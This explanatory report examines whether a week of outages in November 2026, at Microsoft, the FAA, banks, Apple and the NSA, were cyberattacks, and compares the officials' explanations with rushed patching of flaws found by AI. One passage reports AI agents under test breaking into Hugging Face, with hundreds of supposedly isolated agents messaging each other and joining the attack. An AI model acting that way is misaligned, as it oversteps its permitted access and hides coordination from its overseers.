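# Cyberattack fears during the November 2026 outages, and how attacks were ruled out

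## The failures of 12 to 17 November 2026

Computer systems that millions of people rely on failed on four consecutive working days in November 2026. Microsoft's email failed around the world on Thursday the 12th. On Friday the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, halted every departure in the country. On Monday customers of several large banks had trouble reaching their money, and United Airlines delayed flights. On Tuesday Apple's payment and storage services faltered, as did a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spy agency.

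Many people suspected hackers. AI models had found thousands of flaws in widely used software over the previous few months, and attackers could use such models too. The companies and agencies involved blamed technical faults.

### The sequence of events

Microsoft's outage began around 17:25 GMT on Thursday 12 November, early afternoon on the US east coast, and the company announced a full recovery on Saturday, according to Reuters' *Microsoft restores service to Outlook and Teams after global outage* (2026). The failure centered on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud service for email and calendars. Outlook, the Teams meeting software and the Copilot AI assistant also went down. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the outage affected 74 countries.

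The length of the Exchange Online outage varied by customer. Reuters reported that the whole episode lasted more than 24 hours, while Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, reports that it lasted just under a day for some customers. Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, writes that 450 million users lost access to their inboxes, but that figure is probably the total number of people who use the service.

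Britain's National Health Service said some local services had turned to paper records, and a Taiwanese financial company confirmed trades by fax. London's Metropolitan Police could not take some crime reports online but could still respond to calls. The Swiss luxury group Richemont briefly delayed its half-year results, and the American truck maker Workhorse postponed its own results until Monday. Reuters found that organizations running Microsoft's software on their own servers were less affected.

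According to the FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop*, several Air Route Traffic Control Centers, which guide aircraft between airports, began having trouble communicating at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 13 November. The FAA responded with a ground stop, an order that keeps departing planes where they are. That afternoon, Rose (2026) reported in *What we know about the FAA nationwide ground stop* that no planes were taking off at any airport and that millions of passengers were stranded. At the FAA's request, Europe's aviation agency also suspended departures for the United States.

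The order ended at around 8:15 p.m., after more than four hours. It was the longest flight stoppage in 25 years, according to ABC News' *What to know about flights after the US nationwide ground stop* (2026). PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026) calls it the first nationwide stop since January 2023 and the second since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Planes and crews were in the wrong places, so cancellations continued long afterwards. The flight-tracking website FlightAware counted more than 2,500 for Saturday alone, ABC News reported. By the following Wednesday, Deutscher put the total above 12,000. CBS News' *Flights expected to return to normal by Sunday night* reported that the FAA expected the disruption to last through the weekend.

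Two smaller failures happened on the same Friday. One, at the business software supplier Workday, took payroll and timekeeping offline for customers, and Florida Atlantic University was among those that posted notices. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists it among nine incidents, with links to whatever the companies had published. The other was at the AI company Anthropic, which logged elevated errors in its Claude chatbot and coding tool. An FBI advisory about ARTEX, an open-source, AI-driven tool for testing computer security that criminals had adopted, has the same date.

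Hochstein lists no failures for the weekend. On Monday 16 November a fault at JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, caused delays at several others. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘The whole internet screams at once’* that Chase and Wells Fargo customers could not get to their money, and that transfers through Zelle, a service for sending money between bank accounts, arrived late.

United Airlines lost several applications that its pilots use that day, including crew messaging and the system that supplies a departing plane's final weight. Deutscher reports that the applications were offline for 30 minutes and that fewer than 150 flights were affected, whereas an Associated Press headline on Hochstein's list gives the length of the outage as an hour and a half. The longer figure may include the time United needed to get delayed planes moving, but neither account explains the difference. A confirmed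 cyberattack also affected 178 organizations on Monday.

On Tuesday 17 November, the NSA's classified internal network, NSANet, was having problems. *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (Tucker and Toropin, 2026) cites a defense official who described the network as offline. The NSA acknowledged only "temporary degradation", gave no duration, and said that its critical work continued. *NSA Net, agency’s classified internal network, faces unspecified disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) cites a source who said that the network was working on and off, and that the agency staggered arrivals at its Maryland headquarters to keep tens of thousands of people from signing in at once. Another source told Matishak that the network had been unstable for weeks, which would mean the NSA's problems began before Microsoft's.

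Apple Pay, iCloud and the App Store failed on Tuesday morning, and Apple restored many of its systems later that day. Guests could not sign in to Marriott's website or app until the hotel company fixed the problem that same day. The FBI, meanwhile, said its cybersecurity teams were giving technical help to the FAA and to L3Harris, the contractor for the air traffic network. On Wednesday 18 November, the secretary of homeland security, Markwayne Mullin, faced questions about the outages at a House hearing.

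### How large the outages were

No US agency keeps a running count of such failures. The closest substitute is Downdetector, a website where people report that an app or service has stopped working. According to figures Gioino obtained, the site received 6.4 million reports from the United States in the seven days ending on 17 November, four times as many as in a typical week, and 14 million worldwide, three times the usual number.

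Microsoft's outage accounted for most of these reports. It drew nearly 3.9 million in the US and 7.8 million worldwide, more than any other since Amazon's cloud service failed in October 2025. Without Microsoft, the US total falls to about 2.5 million, which is still high compared with roughly 1.6 million in an ordinary week, but much less alarming. Chase drew about 90,000 reports and Apple about 81,000, together less than 3 percent of the US total.

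Those two were still large by the standards of their own industries. Chase's figure was about 165 times its normal level and more than twice that of any other US bank outage in 2026. Tuesday also had the most affected services of any day of the year, with 67 US services showing signs of trouble, compared with 16 on a typical day. Downdetector calls an outage large when one company draws more than 50,000 US reports in a day. It records slightly more than one large outage a week on average, but it recorded four that week. Only two weeks in the previous year had more.

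These figures count complaints, not people affected or harm done. They leave out problems the public couldn't see, such as the slowdown of NSANet, which nobody outside the NSA could have noticed. An analyst at the ratings firm Morningstar DBRS told Reuters that insured losses from the Microsoft outage would be between $300 million and $500 million. The estimate for the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when a security company's faulty update crashed more than 8 million Windows computers, is between $400 million and $1.5 billion.

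### What the terms mean

The argument over these events depends on some words that everyday speech tends to blur.

An *outage* is a period in which a service is unavailable or badly degraded, whatever the cause. NSANet had an outage on 17 November even if staff could sign in now and then. A *cyberattack* is a deliberate attempt to break into, disrupt or steal from computer systems. A criminal who emails bank employees a link to a fake login page has carried out a cyberattack, even if every employee deletes the email and the bank has no outage.

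An *intrusion* is a cyberattack in which someone gains unauthorized access to a system, often without stopping it from working. A thief with a stolen password might copy a bank's customer records for months while its app works normally. A *denial-of-service attack* floods a service with traffic until it stops responding, which doesn't require getting into the system. In the distributed form (DDoS), the traffic comes from many machines, such as thousands of hijacked home routers requesting a shop's front page at once. An outage is therefore the usual sign of a DDoS, whereas customers may see no sign of an intrusion.

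A *patch* is a change to software that fixes a flaw, often a security flaw. Microsoft issues a batch of patches every month. The October 2026 batch fixed about 1,400 security flaws, a record, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). A patch protects a system, but it also changes working software and can break it.

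The *root cause* of a failure is the underlying fault or act without which the failure would not have happened. Microsoft's (2026) report on the email outage describes a dormant defect in Windows and three conditions that exposed it, including planned maintenance and peak North American traffic. The defect is the root cause because servers without it would have kept working under all three conditions.

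*Attribution* is the work of establishing who, if anyone, caused an incident. Matishak recalls that when the NSA's public website went down in 2013, some hackers claimed to have caused the outage with a denial-of-service attack, while officials said the cause was a scheduled update. There are obvious reasons for hackers to take credit for failures they didn't cause and for an agency to prefer a dull explanation to an embarrassing one, so attribution needs evidence from the machines themselves.

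### Why a customer cannot tell a hacked bank from a broken one

When someone checks a balance in a banking app, the phone sends a request to the bank, where one system confirms who is asking, another looks up the account and a third sends back the answer. If any of these systems doesn't respond in time, the app shows an error message or a spinning wheel. The system may have had a bug, an attacker may have flooded it with traffic, or an intruder may have locked its files. The bank's staff may also have switched it off as a precaution after spotting an intruder. The phone receives no answer in any of these cases, so the customer can't tell which one occurred.

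The bank holds the evidence that would distinguish these cases. Access logs show who signed in and from where, change records show what software staff installed that morning, and traffic data show whether requests came from ordinary customers or hijacked machines. Neither customers nor Downdetector have access to these records. Downdetector relies only on customers' complaints and, as Gioino points out, cannot identify what caused any of the outages.

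It can be hard to tell which company has failed. A Wells Fargo customer who could not access an account on 16 November had every reason to think the fault was at Wells Fargo, but it was at Chase. During the Microsoft outage, OpenAI and Anthropic had problems with the features that connect their AI products to Microsoft's. From the outside, one fault at a company that many others depend on can look like several separate failures, and therefore like a coordinated attack.

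A working app isn't strong evidence that a bank is secure either, since an intruder who wants to steal data would want to leave the service running. Someone judging only by the app could suspect a hack that hasn't happened or miss one that has.

### Three views of the week

Some people who looked at these events believed that hackers, probably with the help of AI, had caused some or all of the failures. Senior officials and the affected companies blamed separate technical faults. According to Tucker and Toropin, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters there was "zero evidence" of a malign actor. Others thought it was too early to know the cause, and that officials had dismissed the possibility of an attack too soon.

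## The view that hackers were behind the failures

### Who suspected an attack

Laura Loomer, a conservative activist and prominent supporter of President Trump, made the accusation most bluntly but offered no evidence. She wrote on X that the outages were "very clearly a coordinated cyber attack" and that the country's leaders were lying about it. *MAGA questions Trump administration after wave of tech outages* (Matthews, 2026) reports that she wanted Trump to come home from a trip to Asia. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) reports that she also blamed foreign adversaries and told Americans to keep cash on hand.

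Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, feared the outages might be a coordinated attack, according to TMZ's *Sen. Josh Hawley Says Outages Feel Like Possible Coordinated Cyberattack* (2026). He said that if they were a coincidence, they were "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world" (Mark, *GOP Sen. Josh Hawley on the string of recent outages*, 2026).

Other well-known people asked for information without alleging an attack. Senator Rick Scott, also a Republican, wrote that Americans felt they were "not getting the whole story", as Waldvogel (2026) reports in *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once*. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat likely to become House speaker in January, asked for briefings because he couldn't tell whether "some malignant activity" was involved. Karoline Leavitt, formerly Trump's press secretary, admitted to checking her bank account "with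 a little bit of worry". In India, Basu (2026) found it impossible not to wonder in *Tech outages* whether someone had orchestrated the failures.

Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles*, a poll published on 24 November, found that 46 percent of American voters thought the glitches were no coincidence. That phrase could include people who suspected a shared technical cause, but Conservative HQ's *Are Tech Outages Just Glitches, Or Part Of A Plan?* describes the 46 percent as voters who thought the problems were part of a coordinated cyberattack on US infrastructure. If that description is right, nearly half of voters believed there had been an attack, even though officials had been denying it for more than a week.

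YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026), a survey from 20 to 23 November, also found that 65 percent of Americans were worried about major cyberattacks, including 27 percent who were very worried. This is less direct evidence that people blamed hackers, since someone can worry about cyberattacks and still accept that Microsoft had a bug.

### Why people were ready to believe it

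AI systems had already carried out a large break-in that year. In July, AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The evaluation group METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 joined the attack. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, the day of the Chase outage. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, welcomed the suit the next morning in *Wake up! America's infrastructure is melting* (2026).

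In October, security researchers, many of them using AI tools, had disclosed so many serious software flaws that people in the field called the month "Black October", Waldvogel reports. Two critical flaws were in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). Word of them leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites. So less than a month before Microsoft's outage, fear of hackers really had made some well-known websites hard to reach.

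Hackers had also attacked refrigeration systems at about 700 locations in France through a controller that nobody had updated. France blamed a cyber unit tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to The Under Report's *Your Life Has Chokepoints* (2026), and similar attacks then spread across Europe. *Six Days, Six Giant Crashes* (Kahan, 2026), an article for the Israeli news site ynet, lists the refrigeration attack and another on a French blood bank among the events that encouraged conspiracy theories in November. Americans were also reading reports of an Iranian plan to set off a radioactive "dirty bomb" in Washington.

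During the week of the outages, a post about the FBI's ARTEX warning spread online, and on Monday news broke of the attack that affected 178 organizations. Anyone following the outages on Tuesday would therefore have seen a real cyberattack in the same news reports. It was reasonable to suspect hackers, since attackers and even unsupervised AI agents had recently done roughly similar things, but none of this shows that hackers took down Microsoft or the FAA.

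### Five versions of the theory

People who blamed hackers were making at least five different claims, and each would leave different traces.

Loomer and Hawley had in mind a planned campaign by one group against Microsoft, the FAA, the banks and the rest. This version of the view requires the most evidence, because each system must have been attacked and the attacks must have been connected. If they were right, investigators comparing records from several victims would expect to find the same malicious software, stolen accounts or computers controlling the attacks.

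Loomer's claim about foreign adversaries adds the idea that a hostile state was responsible. After the attacks in France, Iran was an obvious suspect. A government that wanted to disrupt well-defended systems would probably have to get into them weeks or months ahead, so the logs should show unexplained access from before 12 November. Investigators might also find tools they knew from that government's earlier operations. A ransom demand would make state involvement less likely, though some governments do steal money.

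If several criminal gangs started using similar AI agents at about the same time, they could cause a cluster of attacks without coordinating, which makes this explanation easier to believe than a single campaign. Emerson Brooking, an expert on international security policy, told Newsweek that AI had given more people than ever the ability to find and exploit flaws, "potentially against hundreds of targets at once". The Under Report cites a June study by the research organization RAND, which found that AI agents had put offensive hacking within reach of novices. But criminals usually want money, and shutting down a bank's app earns them nothing by itself. If criminals were responsible, investigators should find ransom demands, stolen data for sale or missing funds.

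Others suspected AI acting on its own. On 10 November the FAA confirmed that it was introducing an AI tool for planning flight routes nationwide. Marcus (2026) pointed to this announcement in *What could possibly go wrong?*, a post he wrote after spending most of 36 hours at Newark airport. Coleman (2026) summarised the argument in *The White House Said It Was Not AI Before Anyone Had Checked*, writing that the AI went live on Tuesday and every plane in America was on the ground by Friday.

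This version confuses two different events. If an AI agent breaks into a system, as OpenAI's agents did in July, that is an intrusion, and there should be records of unauthorized access as well as records at the company running the agent. If a new routing tool overloads an old network, that is an accident caused by AI, and investigators would expect the trouble to start where controllers used the tool and stop when they switched it off.

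Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy denied that AI had caused the ground stop. Greenwood (2026), in *AI Probably Didn't Cause the National Ground Stop*, also thought AI was unlikely to have played a direct role, but said that nobody believed the denial and blamed big technology companies for this.

The last version of this view is that a denial-of-service attack was disguised as a fault. Matthew Andriani argued for it in the Fortune article *If it looks like a DDoS attack* (2026). He is the founder and chief executive of MazeBolt, which sells denial-of-service testing, so his company benefits when executives fear such attacks. Fortune disclosed this above the article.

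Andriani started from the officials' statements that a newly installed router made roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and that the FAA's switches and routers became overloaded. He wrote that a flood of requests blocking legitimate traffic is the textbook definition of a denial-of-service attack.

He is right about the mechanism, but a badly configured router that keeps retrying a connection can cause the same congestion without an attacker. The figures he quotes also work out at only 200 to 250 attempts per second from a single device, while the largest denial-of-service attacks involve millions of requests per second from thousands of machines. Old equipment might fail under a much smaller load. An intruder could in principle have set the router to misbehave, but then there should be signs of tampering on it.

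An attack of this kind on Microsoft or Chase would appear as a surge of traffic from unfamiliar machines outside the company. The internet providers that carried the traffic would probably see it too, so one company would have trouble hiding it. Andriani doesn't cite any such traffic or say outright that an attack took place. He argues that the cause matters less to most people than the impact, and that executives should ask whether their own services would survive an attack, a question MazeBolt is in business to answer.

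### What Mullin and Marcus said about AI

On 17 November, Fortune said in a headline that the White House was starting to admit that Americans' bank accounts and airline tickets were "under attack from rogue AI". The article, Lichtenberg (2026), *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*, is about an interview that homeland security secretary Mullin gave to Fox News the night before.

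Mullin told the host, Sean Hannity, that he was 98 percent certain there was no cyberattack, and that the incidents were unrelated. He had checked with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of his department that protects civilian networks, according to Backus (2026), in *Megyn Kelly rips Markwayne Mullin over tech outage remark*.

Tangermann (2026) reports in *Homeland Security Head Says Huge Outages Are Linked to AI* that Mullin then passed on a theory from "one guy in the tech industry". Mullin wouldn't name the man, but said it wasn't Elon Musk. The man blamed "the SI", short for superintelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. He thought programs that write and repair their own code work faster than the systems around them can handle. Mullin compared this to altering house plans, where one change forces others, and said the theory "kind of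 makes sense to me".

This is a secondhand theory about accidents. Lichtenberg himself observes that Mullin's description sounds more like the companies' explanations than like an account of a rogue superintelligence. Fortune also gave the page a milder browser title, in which the homeland security chief "floats AI as the cause". Fox News drew a different message from the same interview and titled its video *Mullin urges Americans to 'breathe' amid tech disruptions* (2026).

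Mullin had gone on television to calm people down, but he raised a new theory for them to worry about, and people in both parties criticized the interview. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, suggested getting some facts "before just saying stuff", and the conservative commentator Megyn Kelly said she had "zero faith" in Mullin.

Marcus took the interview as an admission that AI might well have played a part in many of the outages. He himself said that AI appeared to be "partly responsible", and he described three ways this could happen. Inexperienced people were using AI to write software they didn't understand, a practice known as vibe coding. Companies were giving AI agents unrestricted access to the internet, and criminals and governments were exploiting AI for attacks.

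Only the last of these is clearly a cyberattack. Marcus wrote that nobody really knew how much of the trouble came from malice and how much from incompetence. He told Lichtenberg that he doubted the companies were being fully candid and that he shared the intuition of Mullin's contact. He didn't offer evidence linking AI to any particular outage, though he thought outside researchers might find some in public logs.

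### The arguments for an attack

The timing of the failures, more than anything else, persuaded people that hackers were responsible. Andriani wrote that one failure could be bad luck, but that three in five days, across cloud software, aviation and banking, were a pattern. If a single attacker caused all three, what investigators found inside the machines should also be similar.

The pattern also depends on which incidents are counted. If people can keep adding incidents, the list will look like a pattern whether or not anyone planned them. Marcus included a failure at the rail company Amtrak, then added that it had turned out to be a separate issue. Coleman also included Amtrak, and went back to July for airport outages and the Hugging Face break-in. The problems on the NSA's network may have begun weeks before Microsoft's.

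The targets also seemed suspicious. An enemy trying to frighten a country might pick email, air traffic control, banks and an intelligence agency, and the NSA would be among the agencies trying to catch that enemy. If someone did choose these targets, investigators should find preparation aimed at these organizations in particular. But Marriott's app and Workday's payroll service also failed that week, and they would be odd targets for a hostile government. People remember the failures of important systems more because those failures make the news.

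Some people treated the small failures as rehearsals for something worse. Skinner notes that a 2022 CISA report lists minor incidents among the possible warning signs of a major one. That may be useful advice for emergency services, but it is poor evidence that these outages were an attack. Almost any outage could be a rehearsal, so the idea is very hard to disprove until much later.

A third argument was that the explanations were vague and sometimes inconsistent. Trump said that "very, very old equipment" had suffered a heart attack, while Duffy blamed a new router. Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, said the router did not fully account for the root cause. Andriani complained on 17 November that Chase had not explained its "technical issue" and that Microsoft had not published a full report.

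Early accounts would be vague in a cover-up, but also if engineers didn't yet know what had happened. A better test is whether the accounts become more specific and hold up when outsiders check them. Some had already become more specific three hours before Andriani's article appeared, when Lichtenberg reported that Chase blamed a software bug and that Microsoft had traced its outage to a bug introduced in July.

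Finally, the organizations had a motive to conceal an attack. Andriani said that a technical issue is a maintenance problem, but an attack is a "disclosure event", after which regulators, investors and customers all ask how the attacker got in. He added that this incentive exists whether or not anyone acts on it. Loomer went further and accused the country's leaders of lying.

Organizations do have an incentive to hide a cyberattack, but some of the people involved had a reason to reveal one. Duffy publicly accused the FAA's contractor, L3Harris, of "incompetence". If hackers had caused the ground stop, L3Harris would have had a strong reason to say so, and Duffy might have preferred to blame a foreign enemy rather than an upgrade botched on a Friday afternoon. A cover-up of the whole week would also require Microsoft, Chase, the FAA, Apple and the NSA to mislead the public separately, despite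 thousands of engineers and outside investigators who could contradict them. Such a cover-up should lead to leaks and conflicting accounts from inside these organizations.

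## The view that separate technical faults were to blame

On Wednesday 18 November, five days after the ground stop, three senior officials told Congress that they had found no sign of hackers behind the outages. They described the failures as unrelated technical faults. Officials and outside experts said so many systems might have failed within days of each other because organizations were hurrying to fix security flaws that AI had found, and some of the fixes were breaking things.

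### The House hearing

The House Homeland Security Committee questions officials about threats to the country every year, and it had planned this hearing long before Microsoft's email failed, according to *Cyber concerns and outages hijack worldwide threats hearing in Washington* (Giaritelli and Deese, 2026). The committee's official notice, *Worldwide Threats to the Homeland*, named Mullin and FBI deputy director Christopher Raia as witnesses. Director of national intelligence Jay Clayton also testified.

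Clayton gave what became the official conclusion, that the week's failures were "not a coordinated or state sponsored attack". He described them as separate from one another and "associated with maintenance and technical changes", as quoted in KSL's *Takeaways from Mullin's testimony on cyber outages, the Texas-LSU flight and immigration*. He qualified this with "based on what we know today". Gooding (2026) reports in *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing* that Clayton also said the timing should raise questions and that Americans were right to ask them.

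Clayton oversees the US intelligence agencies, which can look for evidence of an attack in the suspected attackers' communications. Microsoft's engineers can search the company's servers, but they can't listen in on a foreign military unit. If a government had been behind all of that week's outages, Clayton would have been more likely than most people to hear about it. But he also oversees the NSA, which had just had an outage, so he had a stake in how the outages were explained.

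Raia testified that the FBI's cyber teams had taken part in the investigations "from day one" and that there was "no indication whatsoever" of malicious cyber activity in any of the incidents (Matishak, 2026, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*). He said the FBI would keep working with the other two witnesses' departments until it was "120 percent sure". That was sensible, since the Apple and NSA outages were only a day old and a careful intruder might take weeks to find.

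Mullin told the committee he was 98 percent confident that the outages had "nothing to do with our adversaries hacking or going after our system". He had given Fox News the same percentage on Monday night. In between, two more systems failed and investigators had another day and a half to work, so a real estimate would probably have changed, and the number is better read as "almost certain".

He offered less evidence about the cause than about the response. He said that every cabinet member with any responsibility had been involved and that more than 4,000 planes had landed safely during the ground stop. The safe landings are to the controllers' credit, but they don't rule out hackers as the cause. Mullin had relied at least partly on CISA for information about the cause, and KSL notes that the agency had lacked a Senate-confirmed leader since early 2025 and had lost staff to cuts.

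Mullin also announced a phone call with companies to discuss warning customers before large upgrades. He said that the government wouldn't pressure anyone, but that silence led to "a tremendous amount of fear" online.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio had already gone further than any of the three witnesses. In Manila on Tuesday, as he and Trump prepared to leave for meetings with the leaders of China and Russia, Rubio said there was no evidence or reason to believe that the outages involved hackers, criminals, another country or "a malign actor of any kind", according to Price and Cooper (2026), in *Rubio says 'zero' information that US outages are linked*. Trump was more relaxed, saying when asked about the Chase outage that "things like that happen".

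### How the official wordings differ

These denials sound alike, but they make different claims, and some are much easier to support than others.

Raia's statement that there was "no evidence of an attack" describes what investigators have found so far. How reassuring it is depends on how good the search was. If someone initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that hackers caused an outage, and investigators would miss one real attack in five, a report that they found nothing lowers that chance to about 2 percent. If they would miss half of all attacks, the chance falls only to about 5 percent. These numbers are invented to illustrate why the same statement is more reassuring after a month of investigation than after a day.

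To be sure that an outage was not an attack, investigators normally have to find the real cause, or at least rule out every way an attacker could have produced the same failure. Officials could not do this on the evening of the ground stop. In *Lies; Damned Lies; And Incompetent Cabinet Members* (2026), the security blogger hrbrmstr complained that "no evidence of cyberattack" had become "no cyberattack" at that evening's briefing, although officials didn't yet know the cause and had said they weren't ruling anything out.

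The stronger claim had become common by December. The summary of Goldstein's (2026) Fortune article, *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, reads "The outages weren't attacks." The claim had more support by then, at least for Microsoft, which had traced its outage to a particular bug.

Clayton's phrase "not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack" rules out only certain kinds of attack. It doesn't rule out a lone criminal who broke into one bank and crashed its systems, or several gangs acting separately. Elsewhere in the hearing, Clayton said that the events were not "an orchestrated attack by a foreign malign actor", which, taken literally, doesn't exclude an American. Mullin's word "adversaries" has a similar problem, because officials in Washington often use it to mean hostile governments.

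Rubio's comments also varied. The Irish Times headline *Rubio says US not ‘under systemic attack’ after series of tech outages* (2026) reports a narrower denial than his remark about malign actors of any kind. A country can suffer many individual cyberattacks without being under systemic attack, and hackers had attacked 178 organizations that Monday.

Clayton denied a coordinated attack because people such as Loomer and Hawley had alleged one, so his wording should not be read as a coded admission. He had also just attributed the outages to maintenance and technical changes, which leaves little that a criminal could have caused. However, "associated with" is weaker than "caused by". Staff sometimes begin emergency maintenance because they have found an intruder, and the resulting outage would also be associated with maintenance.

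Raia's statement covered any malicious activity in any of the incidents, including by a lone criminal, but Raia said only that no evidence of it had been found. The witnesses confidently denied that a foreign government or a single group was behind the week's outages, and reported more provisionally that nobody had found signs of a smaller attack. Most of the public argument was about whether a foreign government or a single group was responsible.

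### Why so many systems might fail without an attacker

Separate technical faults do not explain why the outages came so close together. The commentator Jay Kuo, in *Patch Me If You Can* (2026), calls the companies' and agencies' explanations "frustratingly unremarkable" when taken individually. Kuo and many others thought that a rush to install patches connected the outages.

Rubio said the outages were "different in their causation", as quoted in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026), and also that companies' patching was at times "creating short-term disruption". These statements are consistent because separate faults can share an underlying cause. On an icy road, each driver makes a different mistake and nobody has to plan the crashes, but the ice makes every crash more likely.

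The argument begins with how easily AI now finds software flaws. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 in November, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to figures from the security firm Qualys in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). The multiple is so high partly because November 2025 had few fixes, a little over 60. October's record batch was slightly larger than November's, if counts from different sources can be compared, but only about eight times the size of the October 2025 batch.

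Organizations have to fix these flaws because criminals have similar tools. Once a patch is released, attackers can also compare the old and new versions of the program, work out what was wrong, and target anyone who hasn't installed the fix. Bank of America disclosed in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed, according to a CNBC report cited by Forlini (2026) in *'A failure of implementation'*.

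Engineers normally try a patch on a test system, then on a few live machines, before installing it on the rest. Yuval Itzchakov, chief technology officer of the security company A Security, told Reuters that emergency patches now go into core infrastructure within hours, often without full testing. These patches also tend to change components that many other programs rely on, such as the kernel, the central part of an operating system.

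A bank might use a payments program from the 1990s that sends messages in a slightly irregular format, which the receiving server has always accepted. If hackers could use irregular messages to break in, a patch might make the server reject them. The patch would work as intended, but payments would stop because nobody had time to test it with the old program. Clayton similarly said at the hearing that he could see systems from many different decades in the committee room, and that mixing old and new equipment on one network made upgrades hard.

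Arun Sundararajan, a professor at New York University, thinks the underlying problem is that fixing flaws has not sped up as much as finding them. He told ABC News that detection is "dramatically better" but that "we don't have a correction system that's equally sped up". An AI model can report a thousand flaws overnight, but someone still has to decide which ones matter, write and test the fixes, and find a time to restart machines that customers are using. An organization must either let known flaws pile up or cut back on testing to keep up with the AI.

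Adam Segal, who chairs the digital policy program at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, argued in his essay *The real reason why everything is crashing* that separate technical faults were to blame. He joked that Silicon Valley could replace its old motto, "move fast and break things", with "move fast and fix things, but still break them inadvertently".

Patching could make a bad week much more likely without causing every failure. If large outages happened independently and averaged one a week, close to Downdetector's usual count, a week with at least four would happen about once a year. At an average of two a week, it would happen about once every seven weeks. The doubling is only an illustration, but it shows how a moderate rise in faults can produce many more clusters. It doesn't explain why the cluster came in the second week of November, which would still be partly chance.

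Experts disagreed about whether anyone had done something wrong. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that this was a "failure of implementation", because the person approving a patch sees the AI's recommendation but not which systems the patch will affect. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance considered it a necessary phase. He compared it to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. He expected the number of fixes to peak and then decline as the software improved.

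Organizations may be able to reduce the disruption in the meantime by delaying most patches until they have been properly tested. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026, of which attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4 percent. But it is hard to know which patches can wait, and the number of exploited flaws may be so low partly because organizations patched the dangerous ones quickly.

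### How well the patching explanation fits

The evidence for a separate technical fault is strongest for the NSA outage. Matishak reports that Clayton attributed it to network maintenance related to PHP, the language with the two critical flaws disclosed in October. Clayton gave a less specific explanation for the other failures. If the NSA had been working on PHP since October, that might also explain why one source thought the network had been unstable for weeks.

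The evidence about the banks is less direct. Three unnamed people told the Washington Sun that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately blamed rushed fixes to flaws that AI had found. Stanciuc relays their claim that the fixes had temporarily overwhelmed the systems. A spokesperson for Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, separately told Forlini that botched patches were linked to both the NSA's outage and the "banking outages". Warner said in a statement that AI was "moving faster than our ability to manage its consequences".

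Warner's support is some evidence for this account, because a senior Democrat had no obvious reason to protect the Trump administration from embarrassment. But his office may have learned about the patches from the same private conversations as the Washington Sun's sources, in which case his support is not independent confirmation. The banks also had a reason to favor this account, since breaking an app while rushing to protect customers looks better than breaking it through carelessness. In public, Chase blamed only a "software bug".

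Microsoft and the FAA fit the theory less well. Microsoft's defect did arrive in a fix in July, but it then sat in live systems for more than three months without causing trouble, as the software developer Chris Woodruff points out in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (2026). More testing might have caught it, but nobody was rushing out a patch on the day the email failed. The FAA's trouble began during an equipment upgrade, not a security fix. According to ABC News, copper wire was being replaced with fiber-optic cable at a facility in Arkansas. Apple mentioned only an "internal update".

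The two largest outages of the week, which also frightened people most, are the hardest to blame on a rush to patch. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, told ABC News that "no one has fully explained anything" beyond saying that patches had caused outages. Clayton's explanation, "maintenance and technical changes", is broad enough to include cables, routers and a bug from July as well as patches. It therefore fits each failure better, but it explains less about why they happened together, because engineers make such changes every week.

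## The view that an attack was ruled out too soon

Without claiming that hackers were responsible, other observers thought officials and companies had denied an attack before they could know, or had published too little for anyone else to check.

### Who wanted to wait

Sean Wiswesser, a former CIA station chief, made this case most forcefully in an interview on the morning of the House hearing. He called ruling out an attack "way too presumptuous on a lot of these things" and asked, "Do we know that within a day?" (Shalev, 2026, *Former CIA Station Chief Says It's "Way Too Presumptuous"*).

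*Former CIA Station Chief Wiswesser Calls Washington's All-Clear "Message Control"* (Shalev and Tradecraft Brief, 2026) gives more of his reasoning. He thought companies were protecting their share prices and the administration was also partly managing the message. He accepted that AI was exposing flaws faster than security teams could fix them, but believed state-sponsored hackers were also at work. He based his argument on how Chinese and Russian intelligence usually operate, not on anything found in the failed systems. He also advises companies on security, so he has some professional interest in their staying worried.

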